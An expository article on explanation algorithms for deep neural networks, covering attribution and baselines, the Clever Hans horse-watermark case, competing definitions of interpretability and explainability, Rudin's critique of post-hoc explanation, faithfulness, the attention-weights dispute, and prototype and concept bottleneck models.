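# Explanation algorithms for deep neural networks: how they are classified and scored, and how explanation differs from interpretability

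## What an explanation algorithm is given and what it returns

An explanation algorithm helps a person find out why a trained neural network gave a particular output, such as a label for a photograph, a grade for a medical scan or the next word of a sentence. It returns something the person can inspect, most often a heatmap over the input that marks the parts the output depended on. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) begin their survey of these algorithms, *Interpretable Deep Learning*, from the fact that a deep network's output does not show the reasoning behind it. They define an explanation as anything an algorithm produces that helps a person understand the model, and they concede that this definition is very loose and that the field has no agreed one.

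The definition covers algorithms that return quite different things. Some score the importance of each input feature. Others find or generate further examples and record how the model responds to them. Still others substitute a simpler model whose decision process a person can follow, or estimate how particular training items affected what the model learned.

### What a deep network computes

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants. It passes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, through a sequence of layers, and a "deep" network has many layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by constants called weights, adds the results and another constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear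 unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The numbers that the units between input and output produce for a given input are called hidden activations. Without the nonlinear function, all the layers together would be equivalent to one weighted sum, and a person could read the importance of each input directly from its weight.

The weights are set by training. Developers feed the network examples with known answers (the training data), measure its error, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many times. They find that direction from the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. A function's gradient lists how fast its value would change if each quantity it depends on changed slightly while the others stayed fixed. Many explanation algorithms hold the weights fixed and take the gradient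 of the output with respect to the input, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel or word.

An algorithm of this kind explains a single number, but a classifier outputs one number for each class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the number for the class being explained, taken before the final step that converts the class numbers into probabilities. This number is called the score and is written f(x) for an input x. The reasons a photograph scored high for "horse" can differ from the reasons it scored low for "car", so each class needs its own explanation.

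Explanation algorithms differ in how much access they need. Some only submit inputs and read the output scores, so they work even on a company's model whose internals are hidden from outsiders. Others need the gradient or the hidden activations, which requires access to the network itself. Algorithms that trace an output back to particular training items also need the training data.

### Why the weights do not answer the question

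*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone with access to a network can give a complete explanation of it by listing its parameters and operations. But no person could use such a list. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and carries out about 10 billion operations to classify a single image.

Besides a network's size, a further difficulty is that a weight deep inside it connects one unit to another, so its value is informative only to someone who knows what both units respond to. For years, evidence suggested that single units were hard to interpret. The best-known example was a unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and much of the field gave up on reading single units. Work from late 2026 has reopened the question. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues,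 as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most units even in very large models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise find that units can be described briefly and behave predictably. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, though making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units.

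Being able to read a network's parts does not yet make the whole network readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units each of 23 open language models must keep, for every word or piece of a word, to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but more units in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A person would therefore have more to read to explain one output of a larger model. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed for a full account of how networks work inside. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned towards research likely to help safety work within about eighteen months. Most explanation algorithms were never meant to give a full account; they answer a narrower question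 about the model and leave most of its computation unexamined.

### The horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs, covering twenty kinds of object, including horses, that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers that did well on it. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises the local patterns in an image as a long list of numbers and then takes a weighted sum of them. On horses, average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the true horse pictures above the rest, was 81.60 per cent for the deep network and 80.45 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier. The difference was not statistically significant.

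They then ran layer-wise relevance propagation, an explanation algorithm, on both models. It works backwards through a model's computation and divides the score among the pixels. The deep network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, a small copyright notice. No one had noticed the tag for almost a decade. Ordinary testing could not have exposed the classifier's reliance on it, because the test photographs of horses had the tag too.

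A heatmap alone can only suggest what a classifier uses, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". The deep network's output hardly changed when they removed the tag. They named the Fisher vector classifier's fault after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its master for cues.

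Deep networks can have the same fault. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained one to separate the PASCAL VOC horses from ordinary pictures, and some of its heatmaps highlighted the watermark, while others highlighted the bars and fences around the animals. Even the deep network in the 2019 comparison had a defect, though with aeroplanes. Its input had to be square, so the researchers padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. Around an aeroplane the padding is mostly plain blue, and the network learned to use it as evidence. People who checked the heatmaps by hand missed this, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found it only when they used a program to sort the heatmaps into groups.

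The source tag is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but is irrelevant to the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for the decision rule built on such a feature. It describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Nothing in these pictures indicated that the network should use shape rather than position. The network did well on new pictures of the same sort, but did no better than guessing once position no longer predicted shape.

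A classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, lists similar faults across many fields, including language models that pick up on patterns in the wording of a prompt.

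As long as the test data resemble the training data, a model can score well using either the shortcut or the intended rule. Data on which the shortcut fails can separate the two, but collecting them requires a guess about what the shortcut is. In the horse case, the guess came from the heatmap. The shortcut was easy to identify there because the tag was a recognisable object that always appeared in the same corner.

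### Terms for the outputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation is a post-hoc method, applied to a model after training without changing it. Each of its heatmaps is a local explanation, which concerns a single output, whereas a global explanation concerns the whole model. The distinction hardly matters for a plain weighted sum, which applies the same weights to every input, but it matters a good deal for a nonlinear model. On ship photographs, the heatmaps from Lapuschkin and colleagues highlighted the wheelhouse of some ships and the sails or bow of others, while the average of all the heatmaps highlighted only the middle of the picture. Grouping local explanations instead of averaging them can still give a more general explanation. The horse heatmaps of the Fisher vector classifier fell into four groups: horse and rider, wooden hurdles and other riding equipment, the source tag in upright photographs,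 and the source tag in wide ones.

An attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its importance to the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the features being absent. They reason that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For images, they suggest a black picture as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list other baselines in use, including the average of the data, a random training item and a blurred copy of the input. Many attributions also satisfy completeness, meaning the numbers add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline.

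An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model err. Gilpin and colleagues describe techniques that can make a network assign any image to any chosen class by changing its pixels too slightly for people to perceive.

### A network with three inputs

A very small network is enough to show why importance is hard to pin down. It has three inputs and computes

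f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) + 0.2·max(0, x3).

The network has two hidden ReLU units. The first computes max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) and enters the score with weight −1; the second computes max(0, x3) and enters with weight 0.2. The part with x1 and x2 comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which uses it to show what happens when one input alone already has the full effect of both. For example, x1 and x2 could represent the head and legs of a horse, either of which is enough to identify it, and x3 a fence in the background that slightly raises the score.

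The task is to explain the score at (1, 1, 1) relative to the baseline (0, 0, 0). At (1, 1, 1), the first hidden unit receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and produces 0, the second produces 1, and the score is 1 − 0 + 0.2 = 1.2. At the baseline, the first unit produces 1 and the second 0, so the score is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The difference to explain is therefore 1.2. Removing an input here means setting it to its baseline value, 0.

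| Inputs removed | Network input | Score | Fall from 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 1) | 1.2 | 0 |
| x1 | (0, 1, 1) | 1.2 | 0 |
| x2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1.2 | 0 |
| x3 | (1, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| x1 and x2 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| x1 and x3 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| x2 and x3 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| all three | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.2 |

The first part of the score stays at its full value of 1 as long as either x1 or x2 is present, so removing just one of them doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 1.0.

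The size of a weight is a poor guide to how much an input matters, even in a network small enough for a person to read every weight. Suppose the second hidden unit computed max(0, 10·x3) and entered the score with weight 0.02. Every output would stay the same, although the weight on x3 would be ten times as large. Sundararajan and colleagues note that training can arrive at either of two such sets of weights because of incidental details such as the starting values. Changing the baseline, however, does change how much of the score there is to explain. With a baseline of (0, 1, 0), the score would start at 1.0, leaving only 0.2 to explain, all of it due to x3.

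With the baseline at (0, 0, 0), commonly used algorithms disagree about which input matters most. One could argue for x3, because it is the only input whose removal on its own lowers the score. One could also argue for x1 and x2, because together they account for 1.0 of the 1.2, but it is then unclear how to divide the credit between them, since neither is needed when the other is present.

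## How explanation differs from interpretability

The three-input network has a formula that fits on one line, so a person can work out its score for any input by hand. For a network of any size, a program could produce a table of how the score falls when inputs are missing, but the table would not make the network easier to follow. Many writers would call the small network interpretable and the table an explanation. But writers disagree about what the two words mean, and some use them almost the other way round.

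### An output and a property

Li and colleagues treat an explanation as something an algorithm produces and interpretability as a property of the model. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...", and Li and colleagues insert "(of the model)" after "ability". Doshi-Velez and Kim had not specified whose ability they meant. In the experiments they propose, the explanation people see can be the model itself or a post-hoc account of a black box, a model whose workings people cannot see or follow. Their definition also relies on the idea of explaining, though they concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Li and colleagues' version has the same problem.

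Explanation and interpretability are separate, so either can be good while the other is bad. For example, an algorithm may return a clear heatmap that has little to do with how the model works, and this doesn't make the model more interpretable. Li and colleagues therefore want researchers to check that an algorithm is faithful (they say "trustworthy"), meaning that its explanations accurately reflect what the model does, before using those explanations to judge the model.

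Some models need no separate explanation algorithm. Li and colleagues call a model fully interpretable if people can understand all of it, such as a limited number of rules, a decision tree of limited depth, or a sparse linear model (a weighted sum with few non-zero weights). They place self-interpretable models, which have a built-in explanation algorithm, between fully interpretable models and ordinary deep networks. For example, neural additive models apply a separate small network to each input and add up the results, so a person can see what each input contributed. If a model actually bases its output on the built-in explanation, that explanation is faithful by construction.

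### Built in or added afterwards

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from the model. He describes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation, given the input and parameters, in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but there is no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

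Lipton counts post-hoc explanation, as well as transparency, as a form of interpretability. He argues that people have none of the three kinds of transparency. Nobody can step through the calculations in a colleague's brain, and how she reaches a decision may differ from how she explains it. If people are interpretable at all, it is because they can give useful accounts afterwards. He also warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading.

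Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, treats explanation and interpretability as competing approaches. She defines an explanation as a second model that should reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. An interpretable model is constrained in form so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the domain. For example, its score may be allowed only to rise as a certain input rises, or it may have to be a sum of separate terms. She thinks the right constraint depends on the domain and that no all-purpose definition of interpretability is possible. She counts a function as a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps it secret, so even a short formula would qualify if a company kept it secret.

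A heatmap makes a deep network interpretable in one of Lipton's senses, but Rudin would still call the network a black box.

### Mechanism and audience

Another group of definitions separates understanding a mechanism from making sense of the result or conveying it to someone. *AI RMF 1.0*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risks, uses "explainability" for a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and "interpretability" for the meaning of the system's output given what the system was designed to do. The distinction goes back to a report for the institute, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), which illustrates it with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation, for the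 driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines the two words in nearly the reverse way. It uses "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings and "explainability" for connecting that understanding to existing knowledge in the field. The formulas that cosmologists use for the density of dark matter haloes are interpretable but not explainable in this sense, because cosmologists know how each parameter shapes the curve, but nobody can say why the curve has that form.

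Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations come about, distinguishes interpretability from explainability by what people do. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability is the capacity to construct an account and communicate it. An explanation can therefore be more or less interpretable to the person who receives it.

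| Source | Term for knowing how the model works | Term for going beyond the model |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | explainability | interpretability (what the output means for the system's purpose) |
| Gambhir and colleagues | interpretability | explainability (how the model fits scientific knowledge) |
| Zhong | interpretability of the model | explainability (an account for a given question and audience) |

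Swapping the labels would still leave some disagreement. Gambhir and colleagues hold that, in general, a model cannot be explainable without being interpretable, because a person must understand some part of a model before relating it to anything else. Broniatowski argues that people form the two kinds of understanding in parallel. In his example, the driver knows what the light means for her without knowing anything about fuel flow.

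Standards bodies have not settled how the two terms differ. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term. It defines explainability as a property of an AI system that enables a given audience to understand the reasons for its behaviour, which is close to what Li and colleagues call interpretability. NIST is revising its framework, so the framework's wording may change.

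People who work with these methods also disagree about the terms. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in language-processing models, most of them in industry and the rest at universities. Seven said that the two terms were interchangeable. Yet ten described explainability as accounting for a model's output, regardless of its internals, and ten described interpretability as understanding the model itself, including its internals. At least two of the seven who called the terms interchangeable must also have defined explainability this way. The sample is too small to show how common each usage is, but the majority's definitions conflict with NIST's, which associate the mechanism with explainability. Dhaini and colleagues also found that the researchers' definitions varied more than the practitioners'.

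### Three hard cases

A linear model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, so multiplying each weight by the difference between the input and its baseline gives exact attributions that satisfy completeness. But if the model has 10,000 inputs, nobody can keep all the products in mind, and reading them at one a second would take nearly three hours. Lipton concludes that linear models this large lose simulatability, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent. The model may still be decomposable if every input has a plain meaning, though he cautions that single weights can mislead even then. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age and infancy.

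Li and colleagues would not call this model fully interpretable, because they require a linear model to be sparse. Rudin often uses sparsity as a measure too, arguing that people can handle only about seven things at once. A plain sum does, however, satisfy one of the constraints on her list. On NIST's definition the model looks highly explainable, since one sentence describes its mechanism. Treating explanation as an output and interpretability as a property fits this case best, because it allows a perfect explanation of a model that is hard to understand.

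When a correct explanation reveals a shortcut, it can be hard to say whether the network is interpretable. Broniatowski reproduces a well-known example in which a classifier labelled a husky as a wolf because there was snow in the background. Suppose the classifier is a deep network and an explanation algorithm correctly marks the snow. The fault is then in the network, not the explanation. But the network may still be interpretable, because "snow means wolf" is an easy rule to understand, and anyone who knows it can predict many of the network's mistakes.

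Lipton describes a more dangerous rule of this sort. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients as safer if they also had asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often in the training data, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A doctor could understand this rule completely, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to treat first would put those patients at risk. Understanding a model therefore doesn't guarantee that it is good, though it gives people a chance to notice the fault before someone relies on the model. NIST's definition makes the question harder because it ties interpretability to the system's purpose, and a label that indicates snow doesn't have the meaning that a wolf detector's output should have.

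The hardest case for Li and colleagues is their own example of two image classifiers, where a faithful algorithm shows that one relies on the parts of the object and the other on the background. Suppose also that the two are equally accurate. Li and colleagues prefer the network that uses object parts because it decides in a way that is closer to how people understand the task. They use the example to show that models differ in interpretability.

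But being close to human practice and being easy to understand are different properties, and a rule can have either without the other. For example, the pieces of the three-input network can form two horse detectors, with every input either 0 or 1. One computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), which is 1 when the photograph shows a head or legs. The other returns x3, which is 1 when the photograph shows a fence. The two give the same scores on a set of photographs in which a fence appears exactly when a head or legs do. The fence detector is easier to understand, but it misses any horse photographed without a fence.

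Lipton's tests for transparency would not obviously distinguish between two deep networks of the same size and design, since a person could not step through either. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest an experiment that might, in which researchers show people an explanation and an input and ask them to predict the model's output. People could well predict the background network's output more accurately. Li and colleagues' example shows which network uses the evidence that people would choose, not which one they can understand.

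### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin's case against post-hoc explanation is a challenge to most of the algorithms in this field. Written out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model that people can understand and that imitates the black box.
2. If the imitation were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original. The original would have been interpretable all along.
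3. An explanation of a genuine black box must therefore be inaccurate for some inputs.
4. The user cannot know for certain whether a given explanation is one of the inaccurate ones. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so the user can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.
5. For many high-stakes decisions an interpretable model is just as accurate, so there is no need to put up with this.

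Rudin's main evidence for the last step concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but according to Rudin, a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate.

COMPAS also shows that an imitation can misrepresent how the original model works even when its predictions are right. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that criminal history and age are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that does not. She prefers to call such imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

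Rudin's argument depends heavily on its first step. Li and colleagues require only the information that an explanation gives to be faithful, and many explanations do not try to imitate the whole model. For example, "Removing x3 alone lowers the score from 1.2 to 1.0" is exactly true of the three-input network at (1, 1, 1), even though nobody could rebuild the network from that sentence. So Rudin's conclusion that explanations must be wrong holds for proxy models that people read as stand-ins for the whole network, but not for every kind of explanation.

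An explanation can be true but too incomplete to help the reader. Li and colleagues concede that an algorithm can easily be faithful by revealing very little, and that the result would rarely be useful. In Rudin's image-classification example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially the same. Each may correctly show which parts of the image the network uses, but neither shows why the network would choose one label over the other. A partial explanation can also mislead. Removing x1 alone leaves the score of the three-input network at 1.2, and a reader who knows only this could easily conclude, wrongly, that x1 plays no part.

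Philosophers have defended explanations that are partly false. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares them to idealised scientific models, which distort their subject but still help people understand it. On this view, Rudin's alternative is no better off, because interpretable models also simplify the world. The comparison seems weakest where a person wants to know the grounds for a decision. A three-rule model may be a crude picture of crime, but if a court uses it, the three rules are exactly how the model reached its prediction, whereas a simplified account of COMPAS is not guaranteed to show how COMPAS reached its own. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) takes the middle position that post-hoc explanations can give people a weak understanding of a model, but not an explanatory one. Some critics in medicine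 are harsher, and *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports their charge that such explanations are "mere rationalisations".

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for structured data, where each input is a meaningful quantity such as age. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent, while interpretable results led to much larger gains because they helped the team correct problems in the data. She accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but expects that designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Gambhir and colleagues, by contrast, see a real drawback in models that are interpretable by design, which can represent fewer functions. They consider highly flexible networks the right choice for something as complex as language.

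The fifth step fails where no interpretable model comes close in accuracy. The doubts about explanations then remain, but there is no ready substitute. Rudin's proposal allows for this case. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates it, nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. An interpretable model also does not always serve its users better. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites a study by Bell and colleagues, who found in two areas of public policy that interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes.

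### Usage from here on

From here on, "explanation" means what an explanation algorithm returns about a model, and "interpretability" means how well a person can understand how the model reaches its outputs. Li and colleagues draw this distinction, which is useful mainly because someone baffled by a heatmap needs to know whether the algorithm has misrepresented the network or the network really does work in a baffling way. That question is harder to ask in Lipton's terms, which count a post-hoc explanation as a kind of interpretability. "Explainability" has too many conflicting definitions to be useful except when discussing someone else's use of the term.

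Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people expect or have marked as the relevant evidence. The usage here is stricter than theirs on one point, because it does not treat plausibility as a measure of how well people understand the model. The fence detector would score badly on plausibility, even though a child could work out its output.

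## When an explanation is true of the model

An explanation can match people's expectations perfectly and still be wrong about the model, which makes it plausible but not faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that an explanation can also be faithful without being plausible.

An algorithm could "explain" any image classifier by outlining the main object in the photograph, without ever running the classifier. Viewers would probably like the outlines because they mark the evidence the viewers would have chosen themselves. But for the classifier that relied on the source tag, the algorithm would outline the horse, and viewers would not see that the classifier had used the tag.

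A classifier might depend on a patch of plain grass in one corner of an image, and an algorithm might correctly highlight that patch. The highlight would make no sense to a viewer, who might assume that the algorithm had failed. But covering the patch would lower the classifier's score, which is some evidence that the algorithm was right.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, for example when a judge sees a prediction that someone will reoffend and believes the reasons shown with it. Even an explanation that helps people make better decisions may be unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when it was right and so make better decisions, although the highlights would not show how the model reached its output. Jacovi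 and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness.

Li and colleagues call an algorithm trustworthy if it "properly reveals the underlying rationale of a model making decisions", whether or not the decisions are correct. Unless researchers first check that an algorithm is trustworthy, its explanations may reflect the algorithm alone. The outlining algorithm would give every classifier a perfect score for using the object, including one with random weights. Li and colleagues cite a check in which a few algorithms kept producing the same explanations after researchers randomised some of a network's parameters.

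Li and colleagues admit that their definition is not mathematically rigorous. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a more practical one, in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. It applies this definition to language models' explanations of their own answers. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the general idea leaves several choices open, such as which altered inputs to compare, so two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, because an approximation always loses information. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

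### The dispute over attention weights

Many networks that process text compute a set of numbers that looks like a ready-made explanation. In the models at the centre of this dispute, an LSTM processes the text word by word and produces a list of hidden activations, h_t, for each word. An attention mechanism then gives each word a non-negative weight, α_t. The weights add up to 1, and the model computes its output from the weighted average Σ α_t·h_t. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap and took a large weight to mean that the word was responsible for the output.

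Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading in two ways. They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word is left out. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between weights and gradients was 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, it was about 0.1. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both datasets.

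Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights in the trained model. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the output. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative film review, the model had put a large weight on "waste". Moving that weight to "was" gave practically the same output, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They found many such cases in every dataset. The clearest exception was a set of hospital records, where changing the weights did alter the output for patients with diabetes, probably because a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis.

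The LSTM makes this possible because its activations for one word also carry information about the words around it. Suppose the activations for each word in the review would alone give a score of −4.6 (a probability of 0.01). Any weights that add up to 1 then also give an average of −4.6, so the score is the same whether "waste" or "was" gets the most weight.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had cut the weights off from the part of the model that computes them. Searching separately for each text also made alternatives too easy to find. They ran four tests of their own:

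- **Equal weights.** They trained the model with every word's weight fixed at the same value. On two sets of news articles, accuracy hardly fell, so these models didn't need attention and could not show whether it explains anything. On the diabetes records, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that is at most 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **New starting values.** They retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternatives for those patients less striking.
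- **A simpler model.** They gave the weights to a network that processes each word without its context. On the diabetes records, it scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole new LSTM to imitate the original's outputs while making its weights as different as possible. It matched the original's accuracy with clearly different weights, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found. Its weights mostly worked badly in the simpler model, with a score of 0.503 on the diabetes records.

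The test with the simpler model shows that attention weights contain information about which words are useful for the task, but not that the LSTM's output depended on those words.

Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, and expected that very different weights could not both explain the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that this depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Finding a second plausible explanation doesn't refute the first, but they accept that their adversarial models give reason for caution when the explanation must be faithful.

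Jacovi and Goldberg trace the trained-adversary test to the assumption that models with the same outputs reason in the same way. This assumption is doubtful because the two horse detectors in the previous section could give the same scores for different reasons, in which case faithful explanations of them should differ. Jain and Wallace's replacement test avoids this problem by using only one model, but a model's output can stay the same after a change to something that contributed to it, as with x1 in the three-input network.

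Later work has not settled the dispute, and the answer seems to depend on the task. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that attention agreed with other importance measures on tasks with two texts, such as a question and a passage, but was not faithful on tasks with one. Similarly, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train adversaries for question answering and for inference between sentences. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

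Experiments on transformers, the networks behind current language models, have given more reasons to doubt attention as an explanation. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examined a transformer trained on a problem in number theory. The input at the prime 31 had the largest causal effect on the output but received almost no attention. The input at 11 was one of the two that received the most attention, yet its effect was not among the ten largest. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention that small language models gave to punctuation and short words such as "of". That attention rose by 16 to 24 per cent, but the models' predictions did not improve overall. However, Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise only over short distances in the text, and some of the predictions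 involved longer ones.

An attention weight is an exact record of one step in the calculation, but finding out whether a word affected the output requires changing something and seeing whether the output changes. The weights can still be useful as part of an explanation. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) acknowledges that they do not directly determine what each word contributes, and uses them as input to a separate calculation of importance.

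### Models that decide by their own explanations

Li and colleagues say that if a model makes its decisions from its built-in explanation, the explanation is "without doubt trustworthy". Jacovi and Goldberg disagree. They regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that researchers must test like any other, and use attention as their example. Researchers can test the claim more fairly on two kinds of model whose designers made the explanation the only route from input to output.

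A prototype network classifies an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. Chen, Li and colleagues trained one such network, ProtoPNet, to recognise 200 species of bird (*This Looks Like That*, 2018). In ProtoPNet, an ordinary image network turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of numbers for each cell. The model has ten prototypes per species, each a list of the same length. It measures the distance from each prototype to every cell, converts the smallest distance into a similarity score, and adds up the weighted scores. During training, the developers replace each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same species, so that people can see a picture of it. For one clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity score was 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for one of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Chen and colleagues stress that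 the network uses these comparisons to classify the image.

ProtoPNet does use its comparisons with prototypes to classify an image, but parts that the network scores as similar may not look similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, altered photographs of birds with noise too faint for people to notice. ProtoPNet then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, scored that match higher than it had scored the real head, and still named the right species.

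In another experiment, which needed no deliberate attack, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint traces in a picture. At test time, they replaced compressed photographs of those species with the originals. The similarity scores dropped sharply, although the two versions look alike to people. The network had used the compression traces as evidence, and a user who saw a picture of a matching wing would not have known. Hoffmann and colleagues could make the network more robust, but it lost some accuracy.

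Prototypes can also be unclear even without noise or compression. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users of a related model often see prototypes that mix several concepts, and *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) describes how several prototypes can match the same part of the image.

Li and colleagues' claim therefore holds for ProtoPNet's similarity scores, which determine the output, but not for the pictures used to show people what the scores mean.

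A concept bottleneck model explains its predictions in words instead of pictures. It first predicts a set of concepts that people have chosen, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. It was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. For classifying birds from 112 concepts, their best version had an error rate of 19.9 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. A radiologist who disagrees with the X-ray model about a bone spur can correct that concept and see how the grade changes.

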